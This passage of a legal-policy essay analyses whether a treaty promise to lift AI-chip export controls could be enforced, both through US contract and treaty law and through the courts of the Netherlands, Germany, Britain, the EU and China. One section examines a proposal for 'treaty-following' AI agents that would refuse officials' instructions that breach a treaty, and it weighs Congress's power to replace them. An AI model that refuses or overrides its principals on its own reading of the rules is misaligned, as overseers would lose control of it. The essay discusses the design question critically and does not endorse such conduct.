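- *Unmistakable terms.* Courts do not read a government contract as surrendering sovereign power unless it does so unmistakably. The government argued that no contract had clearly promised that Congress would leave the capital rules alone.
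- *Sovereign acts.* When the government passes a public and general law, it is not liable as a contractor for the effects. The doctrine comes from *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). The government had sold silk to a merchant and then delayed its delivery by an embargo on rail shipments of silk, and the merchant could not recover his losses.

The Supreme Court rejected both defences by seven votes to two, but no single opinion explaining why had a majority. Justice David Souter, writing for up to four justices, answered the first by reading the contracts as a promise to bear the loss if Congress changed the rules, not a promise that Congress would never change them. A court could therefore award damages without limiting anyone's power to legislate. On the second, he thought that the government could not escape its own contracts through a law that largely had the effect of releasing it from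 them, and that a change in the capital rules was the risk the parties had bargained over. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others agreed that the government was liable, but they answered the first defence differently, because they thought the promise was unmistakable.

A drafter can satisfy both groups with a contract providing that Congress remains free to restrict chip exports, but that the United States will pay a stated sum if Congress does so. Congress gives up no power, and the promise to pay is explicit. This also avoids the problem in *Horowitz*, because a new export law would prevent delivery but not payment.

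*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is even closer to chip licences. Two oil companies had paid the government about $156 million for the right to explore off North Carolina, subject to permits under existing law. In 1990 Congress passed a statute that delayed approval by at least 13 months. The Supreme Court ordered a full refund by eight votes to one, even though the companies might never have received the permits. BIS therefore could not argue in its defence that it might have refused the licences on other grounds.

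A contract protects its holder better than the certificate Chae Chan Ping carried, which the Court treated as a licence Congress could revoke. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Court held that Congress could not cancel the government's insurance contracts with veterans just to save money. But it added that Congress can withdraw the government's consent to be sued, which would leave the holder with a right that no court could enforce.

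### Why the claim cannot rest on the treaty

People who want more than $10,000 from the United States for breach of contract must normally go to the Court of Federal Claims. If they win, the government pays them from a standing fund without a new vote by Congress. But under section 1502 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, that court cannot hear a claim "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty" unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress adopted the rule in 1863, when it gave the court more power but did not want it to decide diplomatic disputes.

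A chip buyer who sued the United States for damages over a breach of the model clause would therefore lose at once, even if the clause were self-executing. If the treaty expressly promised compensation, still no court could hear the claim.

The Supreme Court narrowed the bar in *United States v. Weld* (1888). Britain had paid the United States for damage done by Confederate warships, under a treaty and an arbitration, and Congress had passed a statute to distribute the money. A claimant under that statute could sue because the right came from Congress, even though the money originated in the treaty. A chip contract should likewise be authorised by statute, refer to the treaty as little as possible, and make payment depend on a simple fact, such as BIS not having allowed delivery by a certain day. A contract that pays "if the United States breaches Article 5 of the treaty" gives a judge a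 reason to dismiss the case. The safest course is for Congress to use the exception in section 1502 by stating that the court may hear these claims.

A careless contract could also fail for three smaller reasons. Courts presume that a statute does not create a contract, so there must be a separate signed document. Federal officials cannot promise open-ended payments without authority from Congress. And foreigners can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own government lets Americans sue it in the same way, which could start a long argument about Chinese law. The buyer might avoid that argument by signing through an American subsidiary.

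### A worked example

Suppose a data-centre company orders $2 billion of AI chips at the start of 2027 for delivery on 1 January 2032. It pays the full price into an account at the US Treasury, which will pass the money to the chip maker on delivery. In a contract authorised by statute, the Commerce Department promises that if US law delays delivery while the company's country holds a certificate, the United States will pay the company 10 per cent of the price for each year of delay. The company may also cancel and get its money back with 4 per cent simple interest a year.

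In 2031 Congress extends the controls to the end of 2036. If the company waits, the United States pays it $200 million a year, or $1 billion in all. If it cancels after two years, it receives:

| Payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for delay | 2 years × 10% × $2 billion | $400 million |
| Refund | The price paid in 2027 | $2 billion |
| Interest | 7 years × 4% × $2 billion | $560 million |
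| Total | | $2.96 billion |

Only the first $400 million is a price for breaking the promise. The rest repays the company's money with interest. The contract still needs the interest clause, because the United States owes interest on contract claims only if a contract or statute expressly provides for it.

A bill of $200 million a year would not deter Congress, because the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $200 million roughly every 15 minutes. Fifty such contracts would raise the bill to $10 billion a year, and the Congressional Budget Office would presumably include that in its estimate of what the extension would cost. But buyers would then have to leave $100 billion with the Treasury for five years, and Washington could freeze it. Iran was still bargaining for its own frozen money in 2026. A deposit of 5 per cent would be enough to make a contract and would give Washington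 much less to freeze.

A higher rate would deter Congress more, but judges might not enforce it. They enforce a fixed payment if it was a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not if it is really a punishment. The government lost on this ground in *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), when it tried to collect a fixed sum from a company that had been late in getting dried eggs ready for inspection. The buyer could justify a rate of 10 per cent by pointing to the cost of renting computing power elsewhere, but would struggle to justify 50 per cent. If Congress wants a rate high enough to be a strong deterrent, it should write the rate into the authorising statute instead of leaving it to the contract.

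Contracts for nuclear waste are good evidence that the government can pay damages for decades without doing what it promised. Under a 1982 law, the Energy Department signed contracts to start removing spent fuel from nuclear power stations by 31 January 1998, and the utilities paid fees in return. The department has still not begun. Courts have held the government liable, and it has paid the utilities more than $10 billion. The money comes mostly from the standing fund for judgments, so neither the department nor its congressional committees has had to give anything up. Contracts for chips would work better if BIS or another agency had to ask Congress each year for the money to pay damages, but Congress could then refuse.

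The buyers also might not be paid quickly. Glendale Federal lost its goodwill in 1989. A trial judge awarded it $909 million, but its claim was not settled until 2004, when an appeals court upheld a smaller award of about $381 million. The prospect of damages did not stop Congress in 1989, even though several members warned that the bill would break agreements with the savings institutions.

Money also may not be what the partner wants. A company can use its compensation to rent computing power, if anyone will sell it, but a government that gave up its own AI programme in return for chips in 2032 might find money a poor substitute for them.

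### Could AI agents hold a government to its word?

*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, would build the commitment into software. States would deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, designed to follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. The other parties would then have less need for intrusive monitoring. The proposal also sets out to address an obstacle to an AI agreement that is very close to the worry behind the model clause, the fear that states will not keep enforcing early promises to share the benefits of AI. It describes the mechanism as "self-executing", meaning that the agents would carry out the treaty automatically, but the mechanism would not make the treaty enforceable in an American court.

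The proposal suggests export controls as one use for such agents. Suppose that by 2032 BIS uses them to process licence applications. If an official told an agent to reject a sale to a certified buyer, the agent would refuse. If other governments could verify how the agents worked, BIS would find it harder to break the promise quietly through thousands of small decisions.

But an agent cannot lift an export control by refusing to act. If the regulations still require a licence and nobody issues one, the exports do not happen. To lift the control, the agent would need authority from Congress to grant licences without an official's approval. This is conceivable, because the proposal allows for treaties that compel actions as well as forbid them, but it is a much larger grant of power than a right to refuse.

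Treaty-following agents would also constrain a legislature less than an official. *Treaty-Following AI* concerns agents that states deploy, but members of Congress would vote for a statute themselves. If they extended the controls, BIS would have to follow the new statute under the later-in-time rule, and an agent that kept to the treaty would be disobeying domestic law. Congress could order BIS to replace the agent, designate a different treaty, or give the work back to people. The software could not prevent this unless the agents controlled something that Congress could not take back, and few legislators would vote to create such agents.

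The partner might still get an early warning if the treaty required notice before anyone changed the agents' instructions. The United States would then have to reveal its plans before it could use the agents to refuse licences. With a few months' notice in 2031, the partner could withhold its remaining concessions.

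## Whether courts in other countries could enforce the same promise

A partner worried that a later Congress could override a US promise might prefer one from a country where treaties outrank statutes. The Netherlands is such a country, and its promise would be valuable because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs a government licence to export them. Germany, Britain, the European Union (EU) and China would have restrictions of their own to bargain over. To compare the courts of all five, suppose that each has accepted the model clause in its own name, covering whatever it exports, and that its officials are still refusing licences in January 2032.

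### Dutch law puts some treaties above statutes

Article 93 of the Dutch constitution makes treaty provisions "whose scope may encompass everyone" binding once the government has published them (English text from ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*). Article 94 bars courts from applying a Dutch law if doing so would conflict with such a provision, whether the law was passed before or after the treaty. If the Dutch parliament extended the controls in 2031, a Dutch judge would have to disregard the extension, whereas an American judge would normally apply it.

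Both articles also cover decisions of international bodies, so a Dutch court could treat an AI body's certificate as law. It would first have to accept that a certificate for one country has the general scope that Article 93 requires. By contrast, an American court in the ozone case treated an international body's decisions as political commitments.

Dutch lawyers say that a treaty provision has *direct effect* if courts can apply it without further legislation, which is close to what Americans mean by self-executing. In the leading case, an anti-smoking group, Clean Air Nederland (CAN), challenged the government's 2011 decision to exempt cafés with no staff and an area under 70 square metres from its smoking ban. CAN argued that the exemption violated Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires smoke-free indoor public places, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed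 in 2014. Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands* summarises the ruling as finding the treaty's requirements detailed enough to prevail over a contradictory national law. The court considered whether the provision was unconditional and precise enough for a judge to apply, and did not count the treaty's silence about direct effect against CAN.

CAN then challenged the exemption that still let cafés and restaurants have separate smoking rooms. The government defended the exemption as a transitional measure, but an appeal court rejected that defence, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Non-Smokers Association CAN v. Netherlands*. NL Times' *Ban upheld* (2019) reported that the Supreme Court upheld the ruling and that the prohibition took effect immediately. An export ministry that missed the 2032 date might well try the same defence.

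Vaguer promises are harder to enforce in court. Article 5(3) of the same tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, and a court in The Hague held in 2015 that the article has no direct effect (University of Groningen's *Court decision concerning close ties between Dutch government and tobacco industry*). The model clause is closer to Article 8 because it sets a date and a result. Its weakness is again that it doesn't define "certified".

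The Dutch constitution also requires parliament's approval before the government can leave a treaty, so a prime minister could not withdraw alone, as a US President probably could. But Article 94 would not remove EU restrictions. Some controls on chip-making machines are Dutch, and others are in an EU regulation that the Netherlands cannot promise to end.

### The F-35 cases

The Dutch courts have recently had to decide whether they can override the government on exports with military uses. The Netherlands hosts one of the world's three hubs for spare parts for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. A 2016 general licence with no end date allowed deliveries from the hub to Israel. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the responsible minister reviewed the licence and kept it. Three organisations, Oxfam Novib, Pax and The Rights Forum, asked a judge in The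 Hague to stop the deliveries.

A judge ruled against them in December 2023. According to Vlas (2024), the official who advised the Supreme Court on the case, the judge gave the state wide discretion on security and foreign policy and thought the minister could reasonably have reached her decision. On 12 February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and ordered the state to stop all exports of F-35 parts to Israel within seven days. It found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of the laws of war. EU rules on military exports require governments to refuse a licence when there is such a risk.

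The government argued that neither those rules nor the Arms Trade Treaty had direct effect. The court did not need to decide this, because the Dutch decree on military exports bars officials from granting a licence where international obligations forbid it. The decree had therefore brought the obligations into Dutch law. Any country could do the same for an AI agreement. A single sentence in its export control law, referring officials to the treaty, can save a plaintiff from having to argue about the treaty's domestic effect.

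The Dutch government also argued that a ban would break its promise to the United States that parts could leave the Dutch hub without restriction, a promise that resembles the model clause. The court held that the duties on arms exports and under the Geneva Conventions outweighed this promise. An exporter could therefore use a promise of unrestricted trade to override a Dutch statute, but still lose if the promise conflicted with another international obligation, such as an arms embargo.

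The government amended the licence to exclude Israel four days after the judgment. It also appealed. Dawn reported that the three organisations soon returned to court, complaining that parts still reached Israel through other countries, including the United States. A judge rejected that complaint in July 2024.

On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) set aside the appeal court's order. It held that the minister had no duty to reconsider a licence when circumstances changed, because the treaty and the EU rules only "encourage" governments to do so. But a minister who does reconsider must apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if there is such a risk. The Supreme Court also held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. It gave the minister six weeks to redo the assessment and left the exclusion of Israel in place in the meantime.

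The ruling confirmed that the three organisations could sue. *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025) explains that the rules exist partly to protect civilians from the unlawful use of weapons, the interest the plaintiffs were defending. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) credits a 2020 change in the law with opening the civil courts to such groups, though CAN had already won there in 2014. In the United States, a campaign group would need an injured member and a way around section 4821.

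Pijnenburg and her co-authors expected the judgment to make no practical difference unless something like a ceasefire changed the facts. A ceasefire began two days after they published, but the judgment still made no practical difference. In *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs letter to parliament of 14 November, ministers wrote that one month was too short to judge whether the truce would last. They kept Israel excluded and promised another review within six months. That review had the same outcome in May 2026, and ministers promised another, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026). They had declined to give parliament the first reassessment, partly because it contained information that could damage relations with other countries (Tweede Kamer (2025)).

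Broader challenges have failed. In a separate suit over military support for Israel and trade with Israeli settlements, the trial court rejected every claim (Zwanenburg and Trittenbach, *Dutch District Court Judgment on Military Support to and Trade with Israel*). On 6 November 2025, the appeal court dismissed the attempt to stop all arms exports (DutchNews.nl, *Court throws out lawsuit aiming to stop arms exports to Israel*, 2025).

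ASML or a foreign customer therefore probably could not get a Dutch judge to order a licence for a machine bound for China. The judge would more likely order the minister to decide again within six weeks. That could be enough under the model clause, because the minister would have much less to decide. The Supreme Court held back because assessing risk involves political judgement and secret information, but a judge needs neither to see that 1 January 2032 has passed. Vlas had argued that courts should review the government more closely when the legal standard is more specific, even in foreign policy. The Supreme Court did not adopt his view for F-35 parts, but an exporter with a fixed date and a valid certificate would have good reason to raise it again.

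### Germany lets the later statute win

German companies make the mirrors and lasers inside ASML's most advanced machines. Article 59 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the legislature to approve important treaties by statute. The treaty then becomes part of German law with the same rank as that statute, and courts can apply any provision that is precise enough.

In December 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court decided whether a later statute could depart from such a treaty. A 1985 tax treaty with Turkey exempted wages earned there from German tax. The German parliament later allowed such exemptions only to taxpayers who proved that they had paid the foreign tax or that the other country had waived it. A man who worked in Turkey in 2004 could not prove either, so Germany taxed his wages. Germany's highest tax court thought the newer rule was unconstitutional and referred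 the case to the Constitutional Court.

The Constitutional Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that voters give each parliament power for a limited time, so a later parliament must be free to change earlier statutes, including those that approve treaties. Under the Basic Law's principle of openness to international law, judges should read statutes to fit treaties where they can, but the court held that this principle does not make every treaty superior to every statute. Only the general rules of international law, such as customary law, have that rank. One of these rules is that states must keep their treaties, but it does not give each treaty's contents the same rank.

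Justice Doris König dissented. She thought a parliament that breaks a treaty should have to justify doing so, and that judges should weigh the parliament's democratic freedom against the rule of law in each case. Her approach would help the model clause, because a parliament that had accepted five years of another country's restraint would need a good reason to break the treaty.

Under the majority's approach, a German exporter would be in roughly the same position as an American exporter relying on a self-executing clause, but could get into court more easily. The Basic Law guarantees a judicial remedy to anyone whose rights a public authority violates. A company that is refused a licence can ask an administrative court to order one, though a campaign group with no right of its own at stake generally cannot.

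### Britain and the Tin Council's creditors

In Britain, ministers make treaties, but even a ratified treaty gives nobody rights in a British court until Parliament passes a statute. Parliament can delay ratification, and the House of Commons can keep blocking it.

British judges apply this rule strictly, as the collapse of the International Tin Council showed. More than twenty governments had set up the Council by treaty to support the price of tin. In October 1985 it ran out of money in London, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, including Britain's. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against them. Lord Oliver wrote that a treaty is "not part of English law unless and until" legislation incorporates it, so the creditors could not use the treaty to make the members pay, even if the members were liable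 under international law. A chip buyer who sued under an unincorporated model clause would lose for the same reason.

Britain also had an F-35 case. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel but exempted F-35 parts that went into the shared international supply. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2025 and refused to decide whether Britain was breaching treaties that Parliament had not incorporated into domestic law. The judges thought they had no domestic rule to apply like the one the Dutch decree had given judges in The Hague.

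The promise becomes much easier to enforce in the UK once Parliament has legislated. In *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that ministers could not give notice to leave the EU without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had put into domestic law. If Parliament had enacted the model clause, ministers would have trouble taking away exporters' rights by withdrawing from the treaty. An exporter could challenge the refusal of a licence through ordinary judicial review, which requires only a "sufficient interest". A later Parliament could still repeal the act.

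### The European Union's argument from reciprocity

An agreement that the EU itself concludes binds its institutions and member states, and becomes part of EU law when it enters into force. It ranks above EU regulations, so a later regulation does not override it. A company can normally rely on a clear and unconditional provision of the agreement, usually by suing in a national court. That court can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

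In *Kupferberg* (1982), a German importer of Portuguese wine relied on a tax clause in a trade agreement between the European Economic Community and Portugal, which was not yet a member. Several governments objected that Portuguese courts might not enforce the clause in return. The Court of Justice ruled that each party must perform the agreement in good faith but may choose the legal means of doing so. It held that performance was not unequal merely because courts on one side applied a clause directly and courts on the other did not.

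Seventeen years later, the court reached the opposite result on WTO law. In *Portugal v. Council* (1999), Portugal, by then a member, asked the court to annul a decision approving textile deals with India and Pakistan because it thought the decision violated WTO rules. The court refused to test the decision against those rules.

The court's first reason was that WTO law lets a government that breaks the rules negotiate, offering compensation for a time while it works out how to comply. EU negotiators would lose that option if judges had to set aside every conflicting EU measure. The second, related reason was that some of the EU's most important trading partners, including the United States under section 3512, did not let their own courts enforce WTO agreements. If only European judges enforced the rules, European governments would have less "scope for manoeuvre" than the governments they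 bargained with. The court distinguished *Kupferberg* because WTO agreements rest on mutual advantage and continuing negotiation. It left an exception for EU measures that refer to particular WTO rules or carry out a particular WTO obligation.

Suppose the EU had promised to end its controls on chip-making equipment in 2032, and Congress had approved the US commitments but barred private suits. The EU's lawyers would argue that the United States could delay and then negotiate, so European judges should leave the EU the same freedom. This argument would be good if the agreement let a late party pay compensation or ask for more time, but weaker if it set a fixed date and offered no alternative to meeting it.

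The reciprocity argument also fits badly when the two sides perform at different times. If China has limited its AI training since 2027 and the EU must do its part in 2032, an EU that delays keeps the benefit of what China has already done, while China no longer has an equal freedom to delay. The court did not have to consider this in 1999, because WTO members owe each other continuing duties at the same time.

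Negotiators may decide in the agreement itself whether domestic courts can enforce the promise. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada provides that nobody can invoke it directly in domestic courts, and an AI agreement could easily copy that wording. If the EU made the promise under its common foreign and security policy, there might be no court that could enforce it, because the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over that policy.

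### China

China's constitution specifies who concludes and ratifies treaties but not how they rank against statutes. Individual statutes have partly filled this gap. For decades the general civil law provided that a treaty prevailed where it differed from domestic civil law, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 has no such clause. Similar clauses survive in narrower laws, such as the Civil Procedure Law.

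China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 does not settle whether treaties rank above or below statutes. Article 30 requires the state to perform its treaties in good faith, but it places treaties below the constitution by providing that they must not contravene it. Article 31 requires the state to take "appropriate" measures to implement treaties, and their application must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Officials could readily cite the national security condition against anyone relying on a promise to end export controls.

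Chinese courts apply treaties in commercial cases. In one case, snow delayed a China Eastern flight from Shanghai, and a Pakistani passenger, Abdul Waheed, missed his connection to Karachi. The Shanghai courts awarded him compensation under the international conventions on air travel, and the Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other judges. Waheed's claim was against an airline over a ticket, so the case doesn't show whether a Chinese court would enforce a treaty against a ministry over its policy.

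A company refused an export licence would have a much harder time. China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets it ask for an administrative review but makes the result final, so no court hears the case. The law on suits against officials separately excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Under a 2002 judicial rule, courts in ordinary trade cases should prefer a reading of Chinese law that fits China's treaties. This resembles the *Charming Betsy* canon, but it only helps a plaintiff who can get a hearing. No private party is known to have enforced a treaty promise against China's central government, and an AI agreement is unlikely to lead to the first such case.

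### Is the United States unusual?

| Where the promise is made | Is the treaty domestic law on ratification? | Can a later statute override it? | Who could sue over the model clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if self-executing | Yes | Exporters, if Congress gives them a right to |
| Netherlands | Yes, if precise and general enough | No | Exporters, buyers and some campaign groups |
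| Germany | Yes, through the statute approving it | Yes | Exporters refused a licence |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, by repealing the implementing act | Anyone sufficiently affected, once Parliament has legislated |
| European Union | Usually | No | Companies, unless the agreement excludes it |
| China | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably nobody |

Germany, like the United States, lets a later statute override a treaty, and Britain gives treaties even less domestic force. China's export law has a limit on lawsuits comparable to the one in section 4821.

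American practice is more distinctive in how hard it is to know whether a treaty promise has effect in domestic law. A British negotiator can say at once that a treaty needs an act of Parliament, and British governments normally get the act passed before they ratify, because they usually control a majority in the Commons. A US President often faces a hostile Congress, and may ratify a treaty whose domestic effect is unclear until a court rules on it years later.

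### Would unequal courts prevent an agreement?

American senators could fairly complain if an exporter could sue BIS over a late licence while no one could sue the Chinese commerce ministry over anything. The easy way to answer that complaint is to bar lawsuits on both sides, as the United States and the EU have done in trade. Unequal enforceability is therefore more likely to weaken the promise than to stop the agreement. Countries with quite different rules about treaties have made treaties with each other for centuries.

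The complaint is also less fair than it sounds, because the two sides need different kinds of assurance. China's main duty would be to limit training from the first day. The United States would rely on inspectors and chip counts to check this, since a Chinese court order would do little to reveal a hidden data centre. The United States would have to lift its export controls years later. If BIS missed the date, inspectors could confirm that on 2 January 2032, but they could not issue the licences themselves.

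A Chinese negotiator could use that difference to argue for access to American courts, but 67 senators would probably want something comparable in return. The treaty could be written to take effect only after each party had shown the others a domestic law ending its own restrictions on the agreed date. American exporters could sue under the American law. If China kept its restrictions past that date, the treaty could let the United States delay lifting its own by the same number of days.
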